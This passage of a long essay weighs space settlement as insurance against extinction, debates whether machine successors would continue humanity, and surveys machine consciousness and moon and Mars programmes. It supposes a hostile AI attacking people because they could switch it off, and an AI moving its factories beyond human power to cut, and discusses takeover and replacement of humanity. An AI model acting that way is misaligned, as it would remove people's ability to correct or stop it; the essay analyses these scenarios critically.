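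The best-known line from the conversation, that AI would simply follow people to Mars, comes from a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, not from Isaacson's article. Taylor reprints part of Dowd's article in *Elon Musk Takes On AI*. In Dowd's version, Musk already saw AI as a danger. When Hassabis said he was developing superintelligence, Musk replied that this was one reason to have a "bolt-hole" on Mars. Hassabis later gave a different account in an interview quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025). He said that Musk wanted a backup planet but had probably not thought much about AI by then.

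According to the investor Peter Thiel, Musk accepted the point only in 2024 and then turned from Mars to American politics (UnHerd, 2025). Thiel's account is second-hand. His interviewer, Ross Douthat, objected that Musk might still believe in Mars but have decided to win some political battles first, according to a transcript on the blog New Savanna (2025). In 2023 Musk drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the rise of AI, telling Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing".

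Hassabis's objection is strong because a hostile AI would not need a rocket to reach Mars. A radio message gets there within minutes, and a colony would probably receive software from Earth all the time. If the colony ran its air supply with the same AI model that had turned against people on Earth, it would already contain the threat. Colonists could cut the radio link or do without advanced AI, but either would make it harder for them to become independent. Ord also thinks that an AI catastrophe on Earth would probably reach every colony.

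Dowd reports that Musk believes AI would not follow people to Mars in some scenarios, though she does not list them. One possibility is that people use AI to design a weapon that works only on Earth. Another is that an AI does enormous damage and then stops working when the power stations fail. These are reasons to put s above zero, but Mars would be a good refuge only in an unusual kind of AI disaster.

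### What machines could keep safe

Machines could look after records with no people nearby. *Elon Musk imagine une stratégie pour préserver le savoir de l’humanité* (Amoussou, 2026) describes Musk's proposal to store human knowledge, perhaps all of it, on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space in case of a world war, another great disaster or uncontrollable AI. Musk fears a new dark age in which people forget how to maintain their technology. The Ukrainian site InternetUA notes that he hasn't explained what the archives would be made of or how later generations would read them.

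Reading archives kept on the Moon is the harder problem. People who no longer knew how to build a power station could not travel there to retrieve the instructions, so a machine on the Moon would have to transmit them to simple radios or drop copies back to Earth. Vaults on Earth would be easier to reach. An archive might speed up a recovery if somebody survived to use it, but it would not by itself prevent extinction.

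Frozen embryos could in principle restore the species after everyone had died. Machines running a store on the Moon could return the children to Earth once it was safe, whereas a probe at another star would have to build them a world to live in. The machines would still need artificial wombs and some way to bring up children without adults. If storage, gestation and upbringing each had an independent 50% chance of working, the plan would have a one in eight chance of success, and 50% is probably too high for upbringing. The embryos would also have no protection against a hostile AI.

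An **asteroid watch** is the most useful of the three and the closest to existing technology. It would lower p rather than raise s. Telescopes have already found more than 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and DART's impact shortened its target asteroid's orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. Gottlieb argues that settling space would help, since spacecraft based around the solar system could reach more asteroids sooner. But the bases for those spacecraft would not need people in them.

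Whether any of this counts as survival depends on who is alive afterwards. A working asteroid watch saves everyone, and a working embryo store restores humanity after a gap. An archive with no readers preserves only what people knew. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports Musk saying that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. Counting that as survival means counting machine successors as part of humanity.

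Some critics doubt that even a human colony would save "humanity", since only a few people could go. John Traphagan, for example, asks which humanity it would save. In *We the Living*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković answers that, biologically, there is only one. He is right about extinction, because the species would continue whichever people went. But the critics' question is a good one about fairness, especially if everyone pays for the colony and a company chooses the colonists.

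### Moving the machines off Earth

Campa and colleagues suggest that fully automated space colonies could protect people from a hostile AI by preventing it and humanity from competing for resources. Nobody would live in these colonies, so they would not be a refuge and would help only if they made a conflict on Earth less likely.

The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much power as civilisation uses, so a machine industry would have plenty of room to grow. If its power use began at civilisation's present level and doubled every five years, it would take about 220 years to need the Sun's entire output. Even then, it could leave the Earth its usual sunlight by giving up a tiny fraction of that output.

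But scarcity is only one reason for a conflict. An AI might attack people because they could switch it off, and more sunlight elsewhere would not remove that motive. Moving its factories to the asteroids would reduce the danger to the AI but increase the danger to people, because nobody on Earth could then cut the factories' power. The asteroid industry would also depend on Earth for chips for the first few decades, so people and the AI would still want the same chip factories. The proposal is more promising for machines that people can already trust, since it would move mines and power stations away from where people live.

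### Whether expansion adds danger

The calculation so far has included only benefits. In 2020 the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that expansion into space is one of the "megathreats". Gottlieb summarises his six reasons. Colonies would create new opportunities for war and allow people to turn asteroids into weapons. They would weaken the restraints on dangerous technology and make totalitarian rule more likely. Their inhabitants might diverge into hostile cultures and even species, and the new technology would bring unforeseen hazards.

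Technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Gottlieb replies that this risk has to be weighed against better protection from natural impacts. That comparison may not favour him, because Ord puts the natural danger at about one in a million per century, and even a small chance of deliberate attack would exceed that. However, an asteroid 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, has some 240,000 times the mass of DART's target, so settlers could threaten a city long before they could threaten humanity as a whole.

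Another problem is that the formula counts only extinction as a loss. If settlers attacked and destroyed Earth but survived, the formula would show no loss, even though billions of people had died. Anyone who uses it should count those deaths separately.

Gottlieb is less worried about new kinds of people, because engineers on Earth will modify bodies and brains whether or not anyone settles Mars. He also doubts that colonists would relax the rules on superintelligent AI, since they would know that distance could not protect them from it. This is his weakest reply, because people on Earth cannot escape such an AI either, and companies here are still competing to build one. He argues more convincingly that it will probably arrive before large colonies do, or alongside them.

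Phil Torres (2018) concentrates on war, expecting that civilisations too far apart for any government to police would live in constant fear of attack. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) traces this argument to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought the same of people without a government to keep the peace. By one estimate that Gottlieb cites, a government can work only where a message arrives within about three months and an army within about six. Mars is well inside those limits and Proxima Centauri is far outside them, so Torres's argument is much stronger against settling other stars than against a reserve on Mars. Distance protects colonies from one another's disasters but also makes them hard to govern, which is a difficulty for those who support settlement as insurance.

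Torres concludes that we should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the course with the best worst outcome, and therefore stay at home. But the worst outcome of staying at home is extinction, so maximin supports staying only if a vast war would be worse than having no people at all. Some people would rather take the risk of war. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), Ćirković objects that Torres neglects the possibility of postbiological evolution. He also warns that arguing against settlement because descendants would differ comes close to arguing against diversity.

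In *Lunacy* (2026), Bramble, a philosopher at the Australian National University, rejects ten arguments for settlement, including the idea of Mars as a backup. He supports space science driven by curiosity, a goal that robots can serve. Gottlieb's chapter came out three years earlier and does not discuss him.

### Whether expansion adds suffering

A colony could protect humanity from extinction and still make the future worse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik judges that settling space would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it. Because many people care deeply about settlement, he would rather let them go ahead in exchange for stronger safeguards than try to stop them.

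Gottlieb replies that more people will almost always mean more suffering, because almost every life contains some. He thinks expansion would be a catastrophe of suffering only if lives were, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. He considers a case in which 10 billion people live on Earth much as they do now, 2 billion on Venus have chronic lung disease, and half a million on Mars are even sicker. He argues that if the settlers' lives are worth living, this future is better, under most reasonable moral theories, than one in which the settlers never existed.

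To find out how much weight someone gives to suffering, Gottlieb borrows a thought experiment. You can create a near-perfect world, but it will also contain 100 people in extreme agony. How many happy people would it need before you would create it? Someone who answers "a hundred" will probably welcome a large, mostly happy civilisation in space, while someone who says that no number is enough will probably oppose it, however well it protects against extinction. Gottlieb leans towards settlement, but without much confidence.

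The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt sets a stricter condition in his 2026 book *The Case Against the Stars*. He argues that nobody should start an effectively irreversible expansion until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. His examples of such expansion include independent colonies able to expand further, so his rule would hold back the self-sufficient colonies needed as insurance against extinction but allow a colony that still needed Earth. It would also hold back self-copying probes sent instead of people.

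## Deciding whether machine successors would count as humanity continuing

The case for settlement as insurance assumes that humanity ends when the last person dies. Some writers disagree. They think suitable machines could carry on whatever was valuable about us, so that a colony of such machines would preserve humanity as well as a colony of people would. Their argument has four steps:

1. What matters about humanity is its intelligence, its experience or its culture, and not its biology.
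2. Machines can carry on what matters.
3. They can carry it further than people can.
4. So people need not go.

The argument works only if "what matters" means the same thing throughout. If it means experience, then machines' ability to prove theorems doesn't show that what matters would continue.

| What matters | Could machines carry it on? | What might be missing if only machines were left |
|---|---|---|
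| Intelligence | Yes, and they already do much of what it involves | Anyone who benefits from it |
| Experience | Nobody knows | Everything, if the machines feel nothing |
| Culture | They already reproduce a great deal of it | People who live by it and care how it turns out |

The third step is well supported for travel, since a probe needs far less energy to reach another star than a ship carrying people. But the probe has to keep itself working after it arrives. Wordsworth, Cherubim and colleagues (2025), in *Applied Astrobiology*, suggest that robotic probes can be seen as part of our species' "extended phenotype", a biologist's term for the things an organism builds, such as a beaver's dam. They add that manufactured machines still differ profoundly from living things, and that self-copying robots are far from practical. Their comparison also supports the sceptics, since beavers would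 be extinct if only their dams were left.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth is only that people *need* not settle space. That is no reason for them to stay on Earth, and certainly no reason to die out. Some of the argument's supporters want that stronger conclusion, but it requires another premise.

### Mind children

Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) gave the argument its best-known image, in which machines are our children because we made them and they inherited our knowledge. Moravec thought that culture had begun to evolve separately from our genes, and much faster, and that machines would eventually let it continue without human bodies. Like other children, they would leave to seek their fortunes, while we, their aged parents, would "silently fade away". He thought little need be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us.

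His version relies mainly on culture, and that argument has grown stronger since 1988. AI models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can explain or write a sonnet. It is less clear whether they take part in the culture they reproduce. The word "children" also makes the outcome sound more familiar than it is. Most parents hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect having children to lead to human extinction.

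The futurist Giulio Prisco has written a book in favour of colonising space. In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025), he recalls seeing *2001: A Space Odyssey* when he was young and identifying with the two astronauts. He never wondered why nobody had just sent Hal, the ship's computer. He now thinks conscious machines with human-level ability could be imminent. They would need no food, air or sleep, and would leave a backup if destroyed. Prisco is too old to go to Mars and had expected to take part in settling space through younger people. He reasons that if robots are persons, he can take part through them instead.

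Prisco still wants to send people, for two reasons. First, his forecast may be wrong, and he thinks expansion into space is too urgent to wait for technology that might arrive late. Second, crewed missions inspire talented young people to become scientists and engineers, some of whom will help build the machines. The first reason lapses when conscious robots arrive, and the second when the robots no longer need human engineers. Prisco therefore supports human settlement as a temporary stage and expects our mind children to take over one day.

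In his essay, he asks us to identify with robots as persons but treats them as equipment when he lists their advantages. He writes that robots don't suffer from isolation or stress, but a conscious mind alone on Mars might well suffer from both. It might also refuse to go. If it is a person, sending it anyway would be seriously wrong, and much of the convenience of using machines would disappear.

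### Shiller's defence of replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes much further than Prisco. He argues that once we can create artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, and can do so with fewer resources, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them.

Shiller starts from the principle, which most people accept, that we should not seriously harm future generations for a small gain to ourselves. For instance, causing severe climate change would be wrong even if the people it harmed would never have been born without it. Shiller finds no good reason to accept this principle but deny that we should greatly benefit future generations when doing so requires little sacrifice from us. If artificial creatures would have far better lives than humans, we would greatly benefit the next generation by making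 it artificial.

He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would end because each generation had fewer children, or none, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He also allows that anyone who wanted children might have a right to them. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do but leaves open whether it would be a duty.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life worth living. He replies that designers could build in the right amount, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced that amount by luck. The second is that we could improve people instead. He replies that starting afresh should be easier than repairing an old design, and that improved people would still need farmland. The third is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could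 vary far more than we do, and that their society could keep a small number of people if that variety isn't enough.

All this assumes that we will be able to make machines that resemble us in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can fairly easily leave out vices such as cruelty. The second assumption looks more doubtful than it did in 2017, because developers can't directly select traits such as wisdom and loyalty for today's AI models. They train the models on vast amounts of data and then try to correct the behaviour that results.

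Shiller acknowledges that readers may take his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. He suggests they might conclude that we can't make artificial minds or can't know that we have, that something about us is irreplaceable, or that we owe future generations very little.

### Successionism now

The word "successionist" now covers several positions. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". Daniel Faggella, the entrepreneur who popularised that phrase, uses it to mean an AI so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Former congressman Brad Carson, who spoke at the symposium, objected that AI could be just a tool. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* discusses a *Wall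 Street Journal* essay by David A. Price that calls people in the industry who are relaxed about our replacement "cheerful apocalyptics".

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues mainly that succession is inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. Even if all four claims are true, the result may not be good. Sutton adds that we can choose to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, but that choice doesn't affect whether humans survive.

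The philosopher Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" hides a more common view. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) separates people who want AI to replace us from people who want to *become* the new beings, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. The investor Peter Thiel seems closer to the second group. Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that Thiel, when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, hesitated for so long that his interviewer remarked on it. Thiel then answered yes, but said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

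The distinction matters here because hybrids and uploads would begin as particular people, whereas a separate AI is related to us only as something we made or taught. Torres opposes both outcomes because people who decline to be transformed could disappear either way.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay, suggests that such ideas spread because they make our replacement seem heroic or inevitable, which relieves the pain of believing both that AI is advancing fast and that it might destroy us. This may well be true, but it doesn't show that successionists are wrong. Shiller's claim that attachment to our own species biases us against his argument likewise doesn't show that his critics are wrong.

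### The quarrel between Musk and Page

The best-known dispute about succession was a private one between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. According to press reports quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Page called Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015, meaning that Musk unfairly preferred humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human.

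Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI exists because of that insult. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived.

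Musk had a reason to tell the story this way, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying a mission to benefit humanity and it helped him to show that he had founded it out of concern for humanity. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift from its original non-profit form and did not depend on what Page had said. Musk also gave a second explanation for the end of the friendship, testifying that Page stopped speaking to him after Musk hired Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher.

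The physicist Max Tegmark heard the two men argue at a party and gave a milder account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In it, Page says that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and that life will have to be digital if it is ever to spread through the galaxy. He expects a good outcome if people don't try to stop or enslave digital minds. Musk keeps asking why he is so confident that such minds wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Being optimistic about what machines would do is very different from not minding if they kill us, and the evidence that Page holds the second view comes from Musk.

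Musk now sounds more like Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in August 2014 he hoped we were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes him writing in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI researcher Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines. It might mean only that he would be proud of what humanity had started, and IBTimes UK notes that he still warns of the dangers of AI. A bootloader normally stays on the computer after it has done its job, so the metaphor doesn't settle which reading is right.

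### Whether a machine would feel anything

Many people who care about the future care about experience. If only experiences are good or bad, a machine that feels nothing has no well-being, and a galaxy full of such machines would be worth no more than an empty one. Shiller's argument fails completely in that case. Moravec's might partly survive if knowledge has some value even when nobody is aware of it.

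Martin Rees thinks the answer depends on whether the machines would be conscious. He told the Greek newspaper *Kathimerini* in July 2026 that very high intelligence could exist without consciousness, and that consciousness may be confined to beings with biological bodies. He would find it very sad if electronic successors could not appreciate the wonder and beauty of the universe, but he thinks we should welcome them if they could do so even better than we can. He has not decided which is more likely.

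Theories of consciousness give conflicting answers about machines.

| Theory | What consciousness requires | What follows for present AI |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | A system that broadcasts selected information to many specialised parts at once | Some AI agents may come close, and engineers could build closer ones |
| Higher-order | A system that represents its own mental states | Some models monitor themselves a little, but unreliably |
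| Recurrent processing | Feedback loops within perception | Doubtful, because most language models pass signals one way for each word |
| Integrated information | Physical parts that affect one another in a tightly unified way | Almost none on ordinary chips, whatever software they run |
| Biological views | A living body that maintains itself | None, however intelligent the AI becomes |

Whether a space probe could be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Under global workspace theory, a probe with the right software might be conscious. Under integrated information theory, a probe running the same software on ordinary chips would not be, even if the software perfectly copied a human brain, though it might be with a different kind of chip.

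In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and 17 colleagues drew up 14 indicators of consciousness from several theories and checked existing AI systems against them. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but no obvious technical obstacle to building one. Their method assumes that the right computation is enough to produce consciousness, which supporters of the last two theories in the table deny.

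Research in 2025 narrowed the question only slightly. The Cogitate collaboration recorded the brain activity of 256 people to test global workspace theory against integrated information theory, and the results contradicted some key predictions of both. So we can't yet identify the correct theory of consciousness by studying humans and then apply it to machines.

Other researchers studied AI models directly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted the neural pattern for a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept correctly about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore have some access to their own internal states, which matters to higher-order theories, but a thermostat also has access to its own temperature, and few people think it has feelings. Cameron Berg and colleagues found that a model more often claimed to have experiences when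 they suppressed its features linked to deception. This is weak evidence of feeling, because models learn to talk about feelings from billions of sentences that people wrote.

The same problem affects nearly any test based on conversation, and it gets worse as models improve, because a better model would describe sadness more convincingly whether or not it was ever sad. We have therefore learned a lot from AI progress in 2026 about what machines can do, but very little about whether they feel. Heather Alexander reports in AI Frontiers that several American states have moved to ban legal status for AI and to reject the possibility that it is conscious. Legislatures can decide legal questions such as whether a machine may own property, but they can't settle by law the factual question of whether it feels pain.

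### A busy civilisation with nobody in it

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an advanced society of machines that feel nothing as "a Disneyland without children". Such machines could spread through the solar system, mine asteroids, build telescopes, publish discoveries and trade with one another. They might even write songs mourning humanity. But none of them would enjoy the music, wonder at what the telescopes found or suffer when a factory failed.

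A civilisation of machines without feeling could arise even if nobody wanted it. If feeling takes computing power and adds nothing to performance, machines without it would be more efficient and would gradually outcompete those with it. If feeling is instead a natural result of the kind of thinking that complex work requires, competition would preserve it. We don't know which is true, and visitors to such a civilisation might be unable to find out.

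Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious counts more heavily against replacing people than against sending machines. If the machines turned out to feel nothing, a future with both would still have people in it, but replacing people would leave nobody. Someone who would replace people because they think there is an 80 per cent chance that the machines would be conscious is accepting a 20 per cent chance of that outcome.

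Some people might take that gamble. If a machine civilisation would contain N times as much happiness as a human one, then somebody who cares only about the expected total should accept any chance of losing everything below

1 − 1/N

For N = 1,000, the formula allows a 99.9 per cent chance of disaster. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Hendrycks warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. The formula shows that his worry is reasonable, but it assumes that the gamble must be taken now or never. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who wants the largest possible happy future, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A consistent utilitarian would therefore wait until machine consciousness was much better understood. Impatience is easier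 to explain by competition between companies or a wish to see the future in person.

### Whose values would go with them

Conscious successors might still want things that no human could sympathise with. Intelligence helps a being get what it wants, but there is no obvious reason it should make the being want what we do.

Successionists disagree about whether this is a problem. Shiller's creatures are kind because their designers made them so. The successionists that Vox describes think it would be wrong even to align AI with human values, because AI could become morally better than we are. That view depends on the hope that greater intelligence brings greater goodness. It may to some extent, since a more intelligent being would make fewer mistakes about the effects of its actions, but it could still know that an action causes suffering and not care.

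Distance makes it harder to keep values stable. Freitas's self-copying probes would need about 10,000 hops of ten light years to cross the galaxy. A value would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all those hops only if the chance of losing it at each one were less than about one in 95,000. Machines can copy files more accurately than that, but a probe that learns from experience would not remain an exact copy. Probes that spent less time on art or kindness and more on reproducing would also leave more descendants.

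The economist Robin Hanson objects that human values will drift too. Our descendants in a million years may find us as strange as any machine would, and we don't usually think this gives us a right to control them. This is a good point about the distant future, but for the first few centuries human children would still get hungry, fear death and fall in love, and they would grow up among people who could argue with them. Those shared needs limit how fast human values change, and a machine has no such limits unless someone builds them in.

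### Who could agree to it

Nobody has the authority to consent on behalf of humanity. Governments represent their citizens for limited purposes, which do not include ending the human race. Even a very large majority would have no right to give up the lives of the minority.

Shiller's proposal avoids this by leaving each couple free to choose, but it would need nearly everyone to agree, generation after generation. If only one person in a thousand declined, about 8.3 million people today, and their numbers doubled every generation, there would be 8.5 billion of them after ten generations. Shiller rejects force, and without it humans would probably never go extinct by choice.

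A milder proposal is to let people live on while AI takes charge. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism*, calls this "handoverism" and says it is common in AI circles but extremely unpopular with the public. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just denied that he or the company supports it. Williams doesn't believe him, citing Amodei's own writing and statements by other Anthropic leaders that Williams considers much plainer. Torres asserts that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people are against AI taking over. That is a guess, not a poll result, though most people probably do oppose it.

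Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects that even the hopeful versions leave people little say over their own future. She quotes someone who builds AI at a large company and expects humanity to lose power permanently. He doesn't prefer this outcome, but he can't see an alternative. Neither his resignation nor Sutton's argument from inevitability amounts to consent.

People who do not exist yet can't consent or refuse, and some philosophers think they can't have a claim to be created either. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. On his view, never building blissful machines wrongs nobody, but pushing living people aside for their sake would wrong someone. Shiller would reply that this view gives us no reason to protect future generations from a ruined climate. But we can accept a duty to whoever will exist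 without accepting a duty to replace them with someone happier.

### Loyalty to our own kind

Page's insult likens a preference for humans to racism. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered the same charge in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent and much wiser aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. A human who agreed and helped them would seem to have forgotten which side he was on. Williams thought our special concern for human beings needs no justification from outside the human point of view, because we care about everything from that point of view.

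This defence has limits, since racists also appeal to loyalty, and loyalty to humans would not excuse torturing a conscious machine. But people can love their own children more than their neighbour's and still treat the neighbour's children well. Preferring that humanity should continue is more like that than like hatred of outsiders, and it doesn't require believing that machines are inferior.

Another answer to Shiller's claim that nothing in us is irreplaceable comes from G. A. Cohen, who argued that we have reason to keep particular valuable things, not only to maximise the amount of value in the world. Someone who owns an old painting might refuse to have it destroyed in exchange for a slightly better one. If humanity is valuable in this way, the existence of a better species would not justify replacing us with it. The argument is weaker if the replacement is enormously better, because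 Cohen did not think that existing things should always be kept, whatever the sacrifice.

The end of humanity might also make present lives worse. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what we do, such as cancer research, would seem pointless if we knew that no people would live after us. If so, being replaced would harm us more than slightly, and Shiller's principle would not apply. However, Danaher uses the same idea to argue for machine successors in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He thinks the prospect of human-like lives continuing sustains us, so beings with a mixture of human and non-human qualities could give us the future we need. He may be right about some people and not others, since a scientist might be content for a machine to finish her work while her father wants grandchildren.

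### Room for both

Shiller argues for replacing humans, rather than adding machines alongside them, because resources are scarce and people use land, energy and materials that artificial creatures could use better. This argument is serious if both must share one planet, but very weak once machines can live in space. Machines could leave the Earth its usual sunlight by giving up one two-billionth of the Sun's output, and they would still have all the other stars.

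Shiller asks us only to make *great* improvements at a *comparatively low* cost to ourselves. Ending humanity to increase the machines' energy supply by 0.00000005 per cent fails both conditions, although someone who insisted on the greatest possible total would still want that last two-billionth. He also accepts that a society of artificial creatures could keep a token number of people, and the whole population of the Earth would be a token number on the scale of the solar system.

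Competition for power and chips in the early decades and the risk that AI causes human extinction are reasons to be cautious about building machine successors at all, not reasons to let them replace humans.

### Tool, heir or mere replacement

Six questions help to classify any machine that someone proposes to send in place of people.

| Question | Tool | Heir | Mere replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
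| Whose aims does it pursue? | Those of the people who sent it | Its own, shaped by what it learned from us | Its own, with no regard for ours |
| Does it feel anything? | It need not | Yes, on evidence that doubters would accept | No, or nobody checked |
| What does it do with human culture? | Stores or uses it as instructed | Understands it, adds to it and argues with it | Keeps records at most |
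| What happens to living people? | They carry on | They carry on, or die out by genuine choice | They lose their lives or their say |
| Who agreed? | Its owners and the public they answer to | The people affected, who were free to refuse | Its makers, or nobody |
| May it refuse to go? | The question doesn't arise | Yes | Nobody asked it, or nobody can stop it |

The Perseverance rover is a tool. An AI that killed everyone but preserved every library would only replace humanity, however much it knew about us. Shiller's creatures would be heirs if his assumptions held and people chose to stop having children. Prisco's robots could also be heirs, but only if he were willing to let them refuse the trip.

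If the evidence is mixed but there is a reasonable chance that a machine can feel, treating it purely as a tool could be cruel, and letting it replace humanity could leave no one to experience anything. A space agency that only needed geological work done on Mars could avoid both risks by choosing a less capable machine that isn't conscious under any serious theory.

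## Choosing who goes first, and when

Space agencies have to decide what to launch long before anyone knows whether a machine can feel or a colony can survive without Earth. They can send only machines, send machines first and people later, send both together, or keep people in orbit to control robots on the surface.

| Policy | What it costs | What it assumes about AI | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
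| Machines only | Usually a few billion dollars a mission at most | Robots can do nearly all the work worth doing | Important jobs stay undone for decades |
| Machines first, people later | The robots now, and the crews later if anyone still wants to go | Robots can build a habitat and keep it running unattended | The date for people keeps slipping, or the empty habitat breaks down |
| People and machines together | Tens of billions of dollars, plus the crews' flights | Robots can do heavy outdoor work under supervision | Crews spend most of their time on repairs |
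| People in orbit, robots below | Much of the cost of a landing | Robots have capable hands but need human judgement nearby | Robots run from Earth do just as well |

Before starting a programme, an agency should write down what would count as signs of failure, because the people running it will later have reasons to overlook them.

### Machines only

Sending only robots, as every mission beyond the Moon has done so far, is the cheapest of the four policies and puts no crew at risk. But it means giving up on settlement, so it suits people who want knowledge or materials. The Space Review suggests that AI-equipped robots like those Tesla is developing could set up mines and factories, though they are a long way from doing everything a person can.

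Failure by robots would be hard to notice, because nobody knows which discoveries they missed. The best evidence would be a list of jobs that scientists have wanted done for decades and that robots keep failing to do. That list includes returning samples from Mars and drilling down to liquid water there. China plans to launch Tianwen-3 in 2028, and the mission could take sample return off the list.

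### Machines first, people later

Pascal Lee, a planetary scientist at the SETI Institute and the Mars Institute, has spent decades leading practice Mars missions in the Arctic and deserts. In a talk in July 2025, he proposed sending "artificial super astronauts" to Mars before people. According to BGR's *NASA Wants To Send AI Astronauts To Colonize Mars*, these robots would make their own decisions and could build shelters and mine materials before anyone arrived. Despite the article's title, this is Lee's proposal, not a NASA plan. Lee expects colonising Mars to take a century and says he does not want to replace people.

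Because the schedule is so long, his proposal does not depend on AI reaching any particular level soon, but it is also hard to test. If nobody lived on Mars in 2080, its supporters could say they still had 45 years left. A stricter version would set a condition in advance, for instance that no crew leaves Earth until an empty habitat on Mars has kept its air breathable for 26 months without help.

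In 2017 Elon Musk aimed for SpaceX to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and a crew in 2024, but neither happened. In March 2025 he said that Starship, the company's giant rocket, would leave for Mars at the end of 2026 carrying Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. He added that people might land as soon as 2029, though 2031 was more likely. But according to Scientific American's *Inside NASA's 'very ambitious' moon base plan*, Starship had still not reached Earth orbit in May 2026. A flight to Mars would also require refueling there, and nobody had developed the technology to do it. By then Musk had changed course, writing in February that SpaceX was prioritizing a city on the Moon and would start on a Martian one in about five to seven years.

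The missed dates are a good reason to doubt the next one, but they are evidence about rockets more than about robots, because Optimus has not yet been tested in space.

China is keeping its crews and its base largely separate. Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* (2026) reports that China plans to land astronauts by 2030. Its robotic programme scheduled Chang'e-7 for 2026 to look for ice near the south pole, and Chang'e-8 for about 2029 to try making bricks from lunar soil. China and Russia also intend to build a basic version of a research station by about 2035. They have described a station that could run by itself for long periods, with people perhaps coming later. This plan requires AI to do a lot, but China has a strong record with lunar robots. All four landings it attempted between 2013 and 2024 succeeded, compared with only about half of uncrewed lunar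 landing attempts worldwide this century.

### People and machines together

On 24 March 2026 NASA announced a base near the lunar south pole and paused Gateway, its planned space station in orbit around the Moon. The launch, landing and cargo details below come from NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026).

| Phase | Dates announced in March | Launches | Landings | Cargo landed | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
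| 1 | to 2028 | 25 | 21 | 4 tonnes | First landing |
| 2 | 2029 to 2031 | 27 | 24 | 60 tonnes | Every six months |
| 3 | 2032 to 2036 | 29 | 28 | 150 tonnes | Continuous |
| Total | | 81 | 73 | 214 tonnes | |

Other published figures differ, mostly because they count different things. The 73 landings include those with crews. In March NASA also spoke of up to 30 robotic landings, meaning commercial deliveries from 2027. In August, NASA (2026) promised more than twenty robotic landings in phase one, but extended that phase through 2029. Scientific American counts 79 launches and the guide lists 81, probably because the magazine used a slightly different version of the plan.

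Phase one of NASA's planned moon base would cost $10 billion. The Fiscal Times' *NASA Plans $30 Billion Moon Base* (2026) puts the first two phases at $20 billion over about seven years and all three at $30 billion. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) lists $6 billion over a decade for commercial deliveries, but it is unclear whether the $30 billion includes this. The new contracts NASA announced in November are worth up to $10 billion according to Dinner's *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (2026), and potentially more than $11 billion according to Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Moon Base Plan Spanning Rover to Rides* (2026). Both figures are maximums, and the contracts probably fall within the base's budget.

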